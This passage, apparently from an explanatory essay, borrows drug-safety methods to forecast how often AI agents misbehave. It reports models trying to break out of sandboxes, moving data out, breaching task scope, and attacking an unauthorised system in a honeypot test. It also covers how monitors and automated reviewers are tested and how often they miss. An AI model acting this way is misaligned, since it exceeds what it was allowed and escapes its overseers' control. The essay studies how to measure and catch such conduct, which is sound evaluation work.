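An evaluator who applied GPT-5.6 Sol's fraction to the two newer models would have forecast that each would obey in about 16 or 17 percent of runs. That forecast would have been reasonable for GPT-6 Sol but poor for Astra, even though the two models made contact almost equally often. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so these fractions may not apply to ordinary use.

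The replayed coding tasks give a more stable result. In a later comparison on 50,319 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had about 150 mild flags for every serious one, and GPT-6 Sol had about 177. Chance could easily explain that difference. But GPT-6 Sol had more flags for exfiltration (moving data somewhere it should not go) than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had fewer flags in total.

Greater ability can also raise the fraction of breakout attempts that succeed. On Sandbox Bench, a test of attacks on the kinds of software that confine agents, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against 1. If GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break out in 100 of every million tasks and Astra in only 20, and these success rates applied, GPT-5.6 Sol would break out about 4.5 times per million tasks and Astra about 9 times. Astra would make 80 percent fewer attempts, which are the warning sign, but break out twice as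 often.

A new product can change the rate of misbehaviour even when the model stays the same. OpenAI used Astra to power dots, agents that stay active and handle a stream of tasks. When it placed ten tasks instead of five between the first and last, moderate breaches of scope rose from 8.6 to 19.7 percent of samples. It saw no severe breaches, but a fraction measured in short sessions may not apply to long ones.

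Evaluators can detect such changes by running the old and new models on the same tasks. They can also measure separately how often a model attempts something harmful, how often it succeeds, and how often safeguards stop it. If only the success rate has changed, they can update that part of the forecast and keep the rest. AI evaluators have an advantage here, because doctors cannot rerun an old trial with a new drug in the same patients. But each new model needs its own measurements, and the last step, from a successful breach to lasting harm, is still the hardest to measure.

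### No disasters to count

Doctors could estimate the progression fraction for Hy's law because many jaundiced patients had died. But level 4 on OpenAI's scale, which means a broader misaligned plan, has appeared only as a false alarm or in artificial cases used to check the monitor. In the replayed coding tasks, none of the 107 serious flags for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol combined were at level 4.

The rule of three would give a misleading upper limit of 2.8 percent for the share that progresses, because each replay covered only a final turn, which gave the agents little opportunity to go further. In real use, monitors and people may also stop an agent after the precursor.

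An evaluator needs about ten severe events to estimate their average number to within roughly a factor of two. If one precursor in ten led to disaster, waiting for that much data would mean observing about 100 precursors and letting ten disasters happen.

By the rule of three, a forecast of 1 disaster in 10 million tasks would become doubtful after 30 million independent tasks without one. A widely used model might complete that many tasks fairly soon. But if the forecast were right, they would cause three disasters on average, so developers could not responsibly use deployment as their main test of the forecast.

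The best reply is to divide the path to disaster into smaller steps and measure the fraction of cases that complete each step in a sealed simulation. An AI might go from a blocked request to a workaround, from the workaround to a stolen password, and from the password to damage. Multiplying the three fractions gives the forecast. If each fraction is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the forecast is uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction. It also depends on whether the simulated people and computers respond as real ones would, which is hardest to check for the final step.

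### What the remedies can establish

Developers can keep some tests out of training. OpenAI built its tests of refused requests and access warnings after it finished training Astra. It also did not design training tasks to match its honeypot test, in which an agent struggling with a hacking exercise can steal the answer from a system it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra's improvement extends beyond the exact tasks used in its training.

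The honeypot test was new to Astra, but OpenAI had penalised the behaviour it measures, cheating and unauthorised actions, in other training tasks. That training may have changed how well this precursor predicts harm. A withheld test also loses its value once a developer starts adjusting models to pass it. The absolute rate also depends on the details of the test. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a later version of the test gave 59.6 percent. Withheld tests are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave in use.

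Counts from real use are better for that purpose. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations differed from the rates in real use by a median factor of 1.5. But the method could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a behaviour just below that limit could still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

Real use also reveals a new problem only after release, when it may already have harmed someone. Outsiders can rarely check the counts because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the conversations are private and often only the developer has them. To calculate a progression fraction from a count of precursors, somebody must also record what happened after each one, as the liver registries do with their patients.

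Models deliberately trained to misbehave can show whether a test works. In a heart study, a medicine known to lengthen the QT interval serves the same purpose. If evaluators cannot tell the misbehaving model from several ordinary ones, they should not be reassured when they find nothing wrong with a new model. Researchers can also let such a model keep running in a sealed simulation and count how often its mild misbehaviour leads to something severe.

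The resulting fraction applies to that artificial model, and a model that went wrong by accident might behave differently or be harder to catch. An easier version of the same check uses edited records. OpenAI tested the automated reviewer that approves or blocks its agents' actions by altering real records to include a forbidden action, with 30 examples in each of six categories. Even if a reviewer caught all 30 in a category, it could miss up to about 10 percent of similar cases.

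AI companies could also pool their reports of serious precursors. American hospitals did this with cases of drug-induced liver injury because few would see enough on their own. If five companies each recorded two cases that progressed to a severe simulated outcome, together they would have the ten events needed for a rough estimate. Pooling would work only if the companies used the same definitions and their models were similar enough for the cases to be combined.

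Some companies already publish individual cases. OpenAI did so for its long-running model, and Redwood Research has offered to review other companies' safety evidence as it did OpenAI's account of accidental grading. Case reports can show that a failure is possible and suggest how it happened. To estimate a rate, evaluators would need the number of runs, the precursors that ended harmlessly, and what stopped the others. They would also need to know how closely each company monitors its agents, because a company that monitors more closely will report more near misses.
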